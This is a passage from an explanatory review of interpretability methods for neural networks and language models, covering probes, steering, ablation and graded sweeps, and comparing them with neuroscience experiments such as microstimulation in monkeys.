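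An ordering test would count any positive difference as a success, whatever its size. In the plant test, a ripe plant raised the estimate by 0.652 on average compared with an unripe one. Eating the first ripe plant gives a reward of 1, but an unripe plant may ripen later, so the true difference should be somewhat less than 1. Playing out both versions would show whether 0.652 is about right.

### Inventory as a sign of progress

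The critic's estimate of future reward starts high in each episode and falls towards zero. Each achievement is rewarded only once, so future reward depends on which ones the agent has already completed. The critic has no memory and has to infer this from the current scene. The tools in the inventory are a good clue because they correlate with progress in ordinary play.

Naderi and colleagues tested this by swapping the inventories of the states 20% and 80% of the way through each episode. The late inventory lowered the critic's estimate in both scenes for 89.06% of the pairs, or 89.96% excluding the 100 pairs with identical inventories, where the swap couldn't change the estimate. This is strong evidence that the critic uses the inventory. Naderi and colleagues also conclude that the critic has learned that the world contains a finite amount of reward.

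To tell whether a critic's estimate is wrong, a researcher has to compare it with the reward the agent actually goes on to earn, on average. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a stone pickaxe at the start of an episode. The agent hasn't yet earned the reward for making one, and it can now mine iron sooner, so a good player could earn at least as much as before. If the critic's estimate falls, the critic may be wrongly treating the pickaxe as a sign that the agent has already collected the reward. But the estimate could also be right for this agent, if its policy never makes a second pickaxe. Letting the agent play on from the edited state would show which explanation is correct.

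Discounting could also bring the estimate close to zero late in an episode. In the episode that Naderi and colleagues illustrate, the agent had almost every achievement except the diamond by step 300 and found a diamond at step 610. At step 310, the reward for that diamond added only 0.05 to the value, so a correct estimate would be low even though the reward was still available.

One expected ordering did not hold. A player needs a wood pickaxe to mine stone, but the critic typically gave a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the inventory effect and list it as a limitation of their method for common resources. The lower value might also be correct, because an agent without a wood pickaxe can still earn the reward for making its first one.

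### What the critic's output leaves open

Naderi and colleagues measured the critic's final output, not a feature inside the network. Their results show that information about tools, water and health reaches that output, but not which activations carry it or whether the policy uses it.

The agent ended 69.0% of episodes by walking into lava, and the critic's estimate was negative in 71.84% of the states just before it did so. Lava carried no penalty of its own, while dying slowly of thirst or hunger reduced the agent's reward. Adding a penalty of 2 for death stopped the behaviour. A researcher could test whether thirst leads the agent into the lava by lowering its drink level in steps beside a lava square and measuring the policy's probability of stepping in.

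Some edited states may also be unlike anything the agent has experienced. Witty and colleagues distinguish states that an agent's own policy regularly reaches, states that only a different policy would reach, and states that no policy can reach from the start of the game. Late scenes in Crafter are often in caves, which an agent could hardly have reached with an early-game inventory.

*State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that value estimates are highly unreliable for combinations of objects that never occur in training. The learned value function it examined gave similar estimates for familiar and unfamiliar combinations. A network's output could therefore stay flat under an unusual edit even if the edited quantity matters, because the network processes the edited state like a familiar one. In Crafter, a researcher could search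 the 10,000 episodes for states similar to each edited one, and report the success rate separately for edits with no close match.

The critic also comes from a single training run, but Naderi and colleagues compared copies saved at different points in that run. The orderings' success rates rose as the agent got better at collecting the relevant items, so the orderings are unlikely to come from the network's architecture alone.

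### Looking inside agents

Researchers have studied internal features in several other agents, with very different amounts of stepwise variation and causal evidence.

| Agent | What researchers varied in steps | Does the agent use the feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Corridor length, thinking time, strength of the intervention | Yes, changing the planned route changes the agent's route |
| CoinRun | Nothing in the game | Yes, removing a feature causes the expected failures |
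| Maze with keys | A number added to every activation in a layer | Yes for marking places to visit, unclear for the offset |
| Water maze | Nothing | Not tested |

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent whose activations keep the layout of the 8 × 8 board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. They trained linear probes on the 32 numbers for one square to predict which direction the agent would next push a box off that square, or that it never would. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square.

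Over the whole board, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The probes also did far better than similar ones that read the board itself. Probes can easily fail that comparison. In Craftax, a more complex relative of Crafter, linear probes for an agent's current goal did no better than probes that read the raw observation, and steering with the probe directions did not redirect the agent.

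Up, down, left and right are categories, so a response curve makes little sense for them. But Bush and colleagues ran a graded sweep on the board by making a corridor 2, 6, 10 or 14 squares long. In these levels, a box sits next to a target at the corridor's entrance. Pushing that box straight onto the target blocks the corridor, which the agent has to enter to reach another box.

Across four corridor lengths, each four squares longer than the last, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 extra waiting steps to solve at least half of the levels. It runs three rounds of computation per step, so every four extra squares took about three more rounds. This would be expected if the agent extends a plan backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the probes showed such plans forming in the longest corridors. Other things also grow with the corridor, including the number of moves needed to finish the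 level. Lengthening an empty side corridor instead would help separate plan length from board complexity.

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short one. They steered at individual squares, using the probes' directions multiplied by a strength α. They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. With α = 1, the agent solved the level by the long route this often:

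| Layer | Agent's path | Random directions | Box's path | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions sometimes worked well too. Their results had a standard deviation of over 30 percentage points for the agent's path in layers 1 and 3, so a single random direction would have been a poor control. The contrast is clearest for boxes in layer 3.

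Bush and colleagues also varied the intervention strength α and found that the success rate was lower when α was too small or too large. They attribute this to weak interventions failing to change the plan and strong ones pushing the activations outside their usual range. The response to steering can therefore be hump-shaped even when the agent uses the feature.

The agent is described as evaluating its plans because it often drops a route that would make the level unsolvable. The evidence for this is a set of examples. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) confirms that changing the predicted box directions in a similar agent changes where the boxes go, but reports no mechanism for comparing the values of different plans.

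*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found that many channels in a reinforcement learning agent's network represent a propensity to move in a given direction, either soon or later. Each channel stores one number for every square. Since a propensity can vary by degrees, a researcher could lengthen one of two routes a square at a time and see whether the channel changes gradually or flips when the other route becomes shorter.

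### False coins and blind spots in CoinRun

In an earlier example, from 2020, researchers studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward, so the critic's estimate is a discounted probability of success. The researchers divided this estimate among features in a middle layer and found some that responded to coins, buzzsaws and enemies.

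The researchers also found clear errors. Once, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature. Another time, it fell from 94% to 85% when the crouching agent looked like a buzzsaw. In both cases, they could say what the feature stood for and why its value was wrong.

The researchers then edited the network's weights to remove the buzzsaw feature. The share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. When they instead kept the original network and made the buzzsaws invisible, the share was 32.20%. Removing the feature caused only about 39% of the increase that making the buzzsaws invisible did, so the network has other ways of detecting them.

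Nobody moved a buzzsaw closer in steps to see how the feature, the critic's estimate and the true probability of success changed together. Watching the estimate during play does not replace this test. When the researchers trained an agent on only 100 fixed levels, the critic's estimate rose smoothly as the agent moved through each level, but the features behind the rise responded to irrelevant background objects. The network had apparently memorised how much time was left.

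### One offset, several targets

Another agent plays a maze game in which it collects a blue, a green and a red key to open locks on the way to a gem. Researchers put each object in turn at the end of the same corridor and had the agent make the same moves. The average activation in many channels shifted up or down depending on the object, but the pattern of activation over time changed little.

The next experiment used a maze with no locks and one object in each of four arms, and added the same number to every activation in a layer. With no offset, the agent went for the blue key in 93% of trials. It went for the green key in 94% of trials with an offset of +4.8, and for the red key in 52% with an offset of −5.8.

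This sweep varies an intervention rather than the game itself. The researchers propose that strongly negative activations mark places the agent still has to visit, and fade as it collects each object. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. If so, a positive offset would imitate a later stage, when the green key comes next. But this doesn't explain why a negative offset leads to the red key, or why an earlier layer favoured the red key at +0.3. The offset reliably changes the agent's target, but its value doesn't correspond consistently to the agent's progress.

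Clamping gave better evidence. When the researchers set the activations to zero in three of the four arms, the agent went to the remaining arm in every trial. It still avoided the clamped arms after the researchers shuffled the objects, so these activations seem to mark places rather than particular keys. Zero is also within the normal range of the activations, whereas large offsets may produce values unlike any that occur in play.

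The rise from −12.6 to −0.8 came from an ordinary episode, in which the agent's position and the elapsed time changed along with the number of objects left. A proper sweep would put the agent in the same spot in the same maze with four, three, two and one objects left.

### Spatial maps in a water maze

In the Morris water maze, a rodent swims around a pool to find a hidden platform. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a simple two-dimensional version. They mapped each unit's activation by the agent's position and the direction it faced as it navigated from 216 starting points. Some maps resembled those of place cells and head-direction cells. Agents with stronger spatial or directional maps more often went straight to the platform, and the relationship was stronger for direction.

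These maps come from the agents' own routes, and Liu and Borisyuk note that the routes are visible in them. The formula they give adds to the problem. For a grid point x, it is

(1/N) × the sum of z × exp(−distance/20) over all N time steps

where z is the unit's activation at a step and the distance is from x to the agent. The sum is divided by the total number of steps, not by the total weight at x. A unit whose activation was always 1 would therefore appear more active wherever the agent spent more time. The direction maps use the same kind of average. An agent that heads straight for a platform in the south-east corner will often face south-east, so its direct route could itself strengthen the directional maps.

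A sweep would avoid this by placing the agent at every grid point, facing every direction, the same number of times. These agents have a recurrent layer that carries information from earlier steps, so the researcher would have to choose what that layer contains. Resetting it would show the response to the current view alone, while averaging over several routes to each point would include the agent's memory. Either way, spatial tuning would be weak evidence that the agent uses a unit to navigate, since untrained networks have spatially tuned units too. Silencing units would have been a more direct test, but Liu and Borisyuk did not do this.

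## Does decoding the quantity with a probe settle the matter?

Researchers used linear probes to find the Sokoban agent's plans, and many claims that a network represents a quantity also start with probes. A probe can find a quantity spread thinly over thousands of activations, where no single response curve would show much. But a probe learns from examples, so if danger rises with dose in those examples and is easier to read, the probe will predict dose from danger.

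### Fitting a probe

A linear probe predicts a quantity y from the activations h by

prediction = w·h + b

where w holds one weight per activation and b is a constant. The usual method, ridge regression, chooses the w and b that minimise

the sum of (y − w·h − b)² over the training examples + λ × the sum of the squared weights

The second term keeps the weights small, which matters when there are more activations than examples. The researcher then scores the probe on new examples, usually by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

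The method gives weight to whichever activations reduce the error. Suppose one activation is the dose plus noise with variance 1, and another is the danger plus noise with variance 0.1. In the training messages, dose and danger rise together and are equal once scaled to variance 1. With λ at 0, the best weights are 0.08 for the dose activation and 0.83 for the danger activation. The probe reaches an R² of 0.92, but its output depends mostly on the danger activation.

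Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe for the dose can also use the danger, even when the dose is free of noise. Suppose dose and danger are both 1 in some messages and both −1 in the rest. A classifier that uses only the dose separates the two groups perfectly, with each point at a distance of 1 from the boundary. One that weights dose and danger equally has a distance of 1.41, and standard training methods tend towards the larger distance.

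According to Joshi and colleagues, a probe that predicts refusals from a layer shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer represents or computes it.

### From dose to activation and back

A response curve describes how the activation varies with the quantity, while a probe estimates the quantity from the activation. Neuroscientists call these encoding and decoding models, and either can succeed where the other fails.

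Let q be the dose, with the values 0 to 4 equally common, and let u be how frightened the sender sounds, with a variance of 50. Activation A equals q + u, and activation B equals u. If q and u are independent:

| Activations | Response curve in a sweep | R² of a probe for dose |
|---|---|---|
| A | rises by 1 per step | 0.04 |
| B | flat | 0 |
| A and B together | one rises, one is flat | 1 |

The sweep immediately shows A's response because it uses the same messages at every dose, while a probe given only A almost fails. A probe given both activations is perfect, since A − B = q, but it assigns them weights of 1 and −1 even though B doesn't respond to the dose. If frightened people report larger doses, a probe can predict the dose from B alone, even though B's response curve is flat.

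*Decoding the Semantic Content of Natural Movies from Human Brain Activity* likewise warns that a spot in a brain scan may carry information about a category even if its decoder weight is zero, and may carry none even if its weight is large.

One remedy is to examine how each activation covaries with the probe's prediction instead of examining the weights. In the independent case, this correctly gives 2 for A and 0 for B. But when fright and dose rise together, B's covariance is positive again. *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes that directions of this "pattern" type capture every feature correlated with the target. None of the probes trained in that paper aligned fully with the intended concept.

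*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) recommends comparing encoding and decoding models on the same data, which can reveal more about the causal structure. In the example, the comparison would show that activation B helps the probe without responding to the dose.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe may also memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes read activations from the language model ELMo and labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary had a random label that never changed, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. (This is a property of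 the probe, and differs from a feature's selectivity for a quantity over its correlates.)

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but much of the large nonlinear probe's accuracy could have come from memorisation. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

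Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. That claim is too strong when the probe could use a correlate of the property instead. For example, a probe trained to predict dose might rely on danger, which correlates with dose. It could still get a high selectivity score, because it would predict dose well and random labels badly.

Other papers criticised the random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) pointed out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task, which makes the task unlike real language and rewards memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real labels. By this measure it was the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other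 experiments indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the activations, so a probe scores worse if it needs more effort to learn the task.

For graded sweeps, the most useful change is to build the control around the suspected correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5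 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

A researcher could run the same control on a dose probe by using messages in which dose and danger vary separately, and shuffling the doses among messages with equal danger.

### Removing what the probe found

A probe can decode the right quantity from a network that may not use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by deleting the information and checking how the model's output changed. Their method trains a probe, sets the activations to zero along the probe's direction, and repeats with a new probe until none can do better than always guessing the most common label.

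They applied it to BERT, which predicts words from their context. A probe could identify where phrases begin with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the most common label. Yet removing this information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing information about coarse parts of speech cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only about 0.09 with importance for word prediction. Six is a small sample, but the phrase result alone shows that BERT's later computation need not use what a probe decodes.

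Removing one direction after another also does a lot of unintended damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests and compared the original method with mean projection, which removes one direction per label, based on the difference between average activations. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any removal.

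| Property removed | Original method | Random directions, same number | Mean projection | Random directions, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For grammatical relations, the original method removed 779 directions, while mean projection removed only 41. In two of the three tests, removing random directions did more damage than the original method, so the damage from the original method was not evidence that BERT used the property. Mean projection passed all three comparisons, as did LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about the property.

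Correlated properties are still a problem, because a probe for one may also pick up the other. Three messages might all have a danger of 1 but doses of −1, 1 and 3 on some standard scale. If the probe for dose weights danger and dose equally, removing its direction changes the danger values to 1, 0 and −1. A model that used only danger would then make mistakes that depend on the dose, and a researcher could easily conclude that it had been using the dose. Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure on real and synthetic text, where removing one property destroyed more of the other as the correlation between them grew. Mean projection would have the same problem here, since messages with high and low doses also differ in average danger.

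Elazar and colleagues' second control gives the model the correct labels for the property after the removal and retrains its later layers. If performance recovers, restoring the property is enough to make up for the damage. In a painkiller sweep, this control wouldn't separate dose from danger, because a model that is given the dose again can compute the danger from it.

### A map of the world in Llama

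*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) is the best-known example of decoding a graded quantity. Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and trained ridge probes on the activations at the last token of each name to predict latitude and longitude. In the 70-billion-parameter model, R² on new places was 0.91. Another probe predicted the year historical figures died, with an R² of 0.84. Nonlinear probes did little better. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have linear representations of space and time and "basic ingredients of a world model".

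They also raised a serious objection to their own result. Suppose the model represents location only as a separate direction for each country. A probe can give each country's direction a weight equal to that country's latitude. It will then predict latitude well, but the latitudes will be in the probe's weights, which came from the labels.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so random predictions would score about 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164 in the largest model. For historical figures, leaving out a century hardly changed the error (0.115 against 0.119). The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance, which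 Gurnee and Tegmark called weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how much of the map is available from word associations alone. Static word vectors summarise which words tend to occur near each other and don't change with context. Barenholtz ran the same kind of probe on them, and on static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which don't confuse places that share a name. These are the results for places and people that have such an article vector:

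| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Static Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors match Pythia, a small language model, on R², as Barenholtz emphasises. But Pythia's typical error is only half as large, and it had to infer which place each name referred to.

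Predicting each place's position from its country's average gives an R² of 0.96 or more, higher than for any of the models. A high R² for the whole world is therefore very weak evidence that a model has information about where places are within a country. Within a country, Llama's predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at only 0.35.

But the ordinary probe understates what the activations contain. When Barenholtz removed everything that a country label could predict and trained a new probe on the remainder, the within-country correlation rose to 0.55. Llama-2's activations therefore contain some information about position beyond the country label, and static word vectors contain part of that information too.

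In 2026, Wu and colleagues decoded latitude and longitude from all 17 models in which they also studied number neurons, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. Each prompt was "The city of" followed by one of 45 city names. R² was between 0.43 and 0.68, with no obvious improvement in larger models, and fell to about zero when they shuffled the coordinates among the cities.

They consider this the most robust of their four findings, because decoding alone doesn't require choosing neurons or a steering strength. It does show that the original result wasn't specific to Llama-2. Shuffling rules out luck, but it doesn't address the objection about word associations, because real cities keep both their coordinates and their associations.

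In addition to decoding, Gurnee and Tegmark held one time-sensitive neuron in Llama-2-7B at a series of values while the model completed sentences about when a song, a film and a book were written. Changing the value could change the predicted decade in all three, which word associations in the input can't explain.

### Testing a probe with a sweep

A sweep can reveal which variable a probe reads. The researcher trains the probe on messages where dose and danger rise together, then freezes it and runs it on messages where the danger rises but the dose stays fixed, such as 500 mg for a horse, an adult, a small child and a cat. A dose probe should give the same output each time. The dose estimate from the probe with weights of 0.08 and 0.83 would instead rise by 0.83 for each unit of danger.

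If the probe fails, the activations may still encode the dose. Training a second probe on messages that vary dose and danger separately can test this. If the second probe succeeds, the first had learned a shortcut.

The same design would suit maps. Barenholtz suggests items whose described location differs from what their names imply. A graded version could describe an invented village X kilometres north of Lyon and vary only X, from 0 to 400. A latitude probe's output should then rise by about 3.6 degrees. Changing "north" to "south" should make it fall by as much, which a probe that responded only to the numeral couldn't do. Barenholtz also notes that averaged word vectors can't test the graded scenarios in the emotion study, where the wording stays nearly constant, so those scenarios are more likely to provide evidence about the model itself.

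Extrapolation is another useful test. If a network has a separate direction for each dose in the training set, a probe can learn them one by one, as with countries, but will have nothing to go on at a new dose. Barenholtz left out whole blocks of history in this way and measured the median error of Llama-2-7B's probe:

| Years of death left out | Median error |
|---|---|
| 936 BC to 1150 | 509 years |
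| 1151 to 1385 | 133 years |
| 1386 to 1599 | 108 years |
| 1600 to 1814 | 97 years |
| 1815 to 2021 | 337 years |

The probe does acceptably on the three middle periods, which have training examples from both earlier and later dates. It does much worse on the first and last periods. The first is very long, which explains some of its error, but the last covers only about 200 years. When a whole continent was left out of training, every set of vectors predicted coordinates worse than a constant guess.

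A probe can also extrapolate poorly even when the feature tracks the quantity. Suppose a feature rises by exactly 1 with each doubling of the dose, and a researcher trains a linear probe to predict milligrams from it at 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 mg. R² on those doses is 0.92, but at 8,000 mg the probe predicts only 4,750 mg, because the feature tracks the logarithm of the dose. A probe for the logarithm would extrapolate without error, so the researcher should look at the response curve before choosing what the probe predicts.

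### Detecting a concept and changing it

A direction that detects a concept well may work poorly for steering. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared six ways of building a direction for a chosen concept, along with sparse autoencoders, on ten models of up to nine billion parameters and 15 tasks, including gender, religion, language and grammatical number.

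Some of the six methods used activations, for instance by subtracting the average activation for "he" from the average for "she". Others used gradients, which measure how a small change in the model's activations or weights would affect its error on a target word. Drechsel and Herbold tested detection by scoring how well a direction separated the concept from neutral text and from rival concepts, and took the worst score. They tested intervention by measuring how far strengthening or weakening the direction moved the probability of the target word, and allowed only changes that left general language modelling almost intact.

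Taking the difference between average activations worked best for detection, while gradient methods worked best for intervention. Steering had roughly twice the effect when the direction came from gradients with respect to the activations rather than from the activations themselves, although both methods added a direction to the same activations. Sparse autoencoder features had the weakest effect on average.

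Suppose, for example, that a concept shifts one activation by 5 and another by 1, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and that the output is 2 times the second activation. The difference of averages, (5, 1), separates inputs with and without the concept by 5.1 standard deviations, while the second activation alone separates them by 1. But a step of length 1 along (5, 1) changes the output by only 0.39, compared with 2 for the same step along the second activation.

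Token position may explain part of the result. The activations for "he" and "she" are identical until the pronoun appears, so those methods had to learn from the pronoun itself, but steering has to act before the model writes it. When Drechsel and Herbold chose sparse autoencoder features from the earlier position, the average intervention score rose only from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the gradient methods.

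*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses one direction to trace causes and another to measure classification accuracy. The first is the plain difference of averages, and the second corrects that difference for how activations vary within each class.

The emotion vectors in Claude also came from average activations, the kind of signal that did best at detection. This evidence suggests that a vector with a clean dose curve could still steer weakly, and weak steering wouldn't prove that it failed to track the danger. But Drechsel and Herbold tested only categorical concepts and measured the effect on a single target word, so nobody yet knows whether the same trade-off between detection and steering holds for a quantity that varies by degrees.

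## Does changing the feature change behaviour by a matching amount?

Neuroscientists have changed the activity of neurons in monkeys and worked out how large a change in the stimulus would have had the same effect. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments in which monkeys watched flickering dots and reported which of two opposite directions they were moving in. Some dots moved together and the rest jumped about at random. The researchers varied the percentage that moved together and plotted how often the monkey chose each direction. This plot, called a psychometric function, shows how behaviour varies with the stimulus, just as a response curve shows how a feature varies with a quantity.

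The researchers then stimulated neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), where more than 90% of neurons prefer a particular direction of motion and nearby neurons usually prefer the same one. On half the trials, a weak current excited a small cluster of neurons while the dots were on the screen. The monkeys chose the cluster's preferred direction more often, which shifted the psychometric function sideways. At one site the current had the same effect as an extra 7.7% of dots moving in that direction, and at another the same effect as an extra 20.1%. The current significantly affected choices at 30 of 62 sites, and at 29 of those it increased choices of the preferred direction.

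The effect was also specific to the neurons being stimulated. In one monkey, two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart preferred opposite directions, and stimulating them biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. Stimulation had little or no effect when the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons didn't cover.

Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) later found a similar shift at 15 of 20 sites and showed that stimulation changed response times as well as choices. This allows a stricter test, because the same equivalent change in the stimulus should account for both. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* used a cylinder with varying depth cues. In one monkey the shift was 0.42 on a standardised scale and the threshold was 0.64, so stimulation shifted choices by about two thirds of a threshold. Expressing the shift as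 a fraction of the threshold makes effects comparable between tasks.

Newsome and colleagues could measure the size of the current's effect but couldn't predict it, because they didn't know exactly which neurons the current excited. In an artificial neural network, a researcher can set the exact size of the change to a feature and so predict its effect.

### A matching test for the dose

Suppose a feature and a model's replies change with the dose as follows. The numbers are invented.

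| Dose (mg) | Feature | Replies urging emergency help |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 8,000 | 1.10 | 99% |

Raising the dose from 1,000 to 4,000 mg adds 0.6 to the feature. If the model's reply depends on the dose only through this feature, then adding 0.6 while the message still says 1,000 mg should produce urgent replies 90% of the time, just as a 4,000 mg message does. If it produces them only 50% of the time, the edit had the same effect as raising the dose by 1,000 mg instead of 3,000. By the same reasoning, the table implies that adding 0.6 at 2,000 mg should give 99%, and subtracting 0.6 at 4,000 mg should give 10%.

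Testing several doses also helps to distinguish a real effect from damage. Suppose an edit damages the model so that it urges emergency help half the time, whatever the message says. Urgent replies then rise from 10% to 50% at 1,000 mg, which would look like a strong effect if that were the only dose tested. But they also fall from 99% to 50% at 8,000 mg, and adding to a danger feature should never make urgent replies less common. A matched edit would shift the curve of urgent replies against dose sideways instead of flattening it.

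The edit has to change the feature in the way that changing the dose does. A different dose can change the feature at every token from the numeral onwards, so editing a single token may have too little effect even if the model relies on the feature. The 0.6 must also be a change in the activations' projection onto a unit vector, because adding a fixed vector to the activations doesn't change a cosine similarity by a fixed amount.

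*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a similar equivalence in language models. It studies how often models behave like a given persona after seeing examples of that persona in the prompt. In its account, steering adds a constant to the log-odds of the behaviour, log(p/(1 − p)), and the examples add to the same log-odds. A given amount of steering should therefore have the same effect as some number of extra examples, just as the current had the same effect as some number of extra dots.

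### Editing a year of birth

In an early study of graded edits, *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024), Heinzerling and Inui changed the facts that Llama 2 reported about people and places. They asked the model about six properties, such as year of birth and population, using 1,000 people or places for each property. They used the activations and answers to find directions along which the activations varied with each property. They then edited the activations for 100 other people or places along each direction in 80 steps, from the lowest to the highest weight in the training data.

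The unedited 13-billion-parameter model correctly answered 1902 when asked when Karl Popper was born. Edits along one of the birth-year directions moved the answer from 1880 at one end to 2012 at the other, passing through 1929, 1957 and 1968. The average rank correlation between the size of the edit and the answer was 0.84 for year of birth, 0.88 for elevation and 0.65 for population.

A rank correlation doesn't measure whether the size of the change in the answer matches the size of the edit. For the German town of Zittau, the model's answer rose from 40,000 people with no edit to 1.3 billion at a fifth of the maximum strength, and later to 7.5 billion, yet the rank correlation was 0.98. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the jumps may reflect numbers common in the training data, such as the populations of China and the world. A test for matching amounts would take the typical difference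 in activations between people born in 1902 and people born in 1929, add it to the activations for Popper, who was born in 1902, and check whether the answer becomes 1929.

The edits also changed answers they weren't meant to change. Editing along a birth-year direction moved the reported year of death with a rank correlation of 0.68, which may be reasonable because people born later usually die later. But the side effects were generally large, and a researcher who measured only the intended property would have missed them. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53. Some of these directions may therefore encode something like "a larger number" instead of a particular property.

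Decoding accuracy did not reliably predict how smoothly the researchers could edit a property. Elevation was the hardest of the six properties to decode (R² = 0.43, compared with at least 0.79 for the others), but editing it had more consistent effects than editing population.

### Editing a verb's preference

In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026), Zhou, McCoy and Frank set a graded variable to chosen values instead of only pushing it up or down. They studied verbs that allow two word orders, as in "gave the child the ball" and "gave the ball to the child". Verbs differ in how strongly they favour one order, and Zhou and colleagues measured this bias on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means always using "to". People and language models tend to repeat a word order they have just encountered, which linguists call priming.

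Zhou and colleagues averaged Llama-2's activations at the verb after a series of sentences with the same verb and word order. Adding this average to a new sentence, with no earlier sentences in the prompt, reproduced the priming from layer 15 onwards. They then fitted a regression that predicts the verb's bias from the main components z of these vectors,

η = β₀ + β·z

where η is a transformed version of the bias that can take any value. To change the prediction to a target η\*, they made the smallest possible edit:

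change in z = (η\* − η) × β / (the sum of the squared entries of β)

If the transformation is the log-odds, changing a bias from 0.3 to 0.7 means raising η by 1.69, from −0.85 to 0.85. With β = (0.6, 0.8), the edit, which is a form of clamping, is (1.02, 1.36), and its dot product with β is 1.69, as required.

They compared three kinds of edit with the original vectors:

| Edit | Predicted relation between a verb's original bias and later use of "to" | Result |
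|---|---|---|
| None | rising | rising |
| Flip each bias b to 1 − b | falling | falling |
| Set every bias to 0, or every bias to 1 | flat | roughly flat |

The falling line is especially good evidence because an edit that merely damaged the vectors could weaken the relation between bias and priming, but it wouldn't reverse it when the researchers flipped the biases. A stricter test would check whether a verb whose bias was edited from 0.3 to 0.7 primes as strongly as a verb that started at 0.7. The regression was also fitted to only 22 verbs, so shuffling the biases among the verbs and repeating the edits would be a useful control.

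### Encoded, steerable and unused

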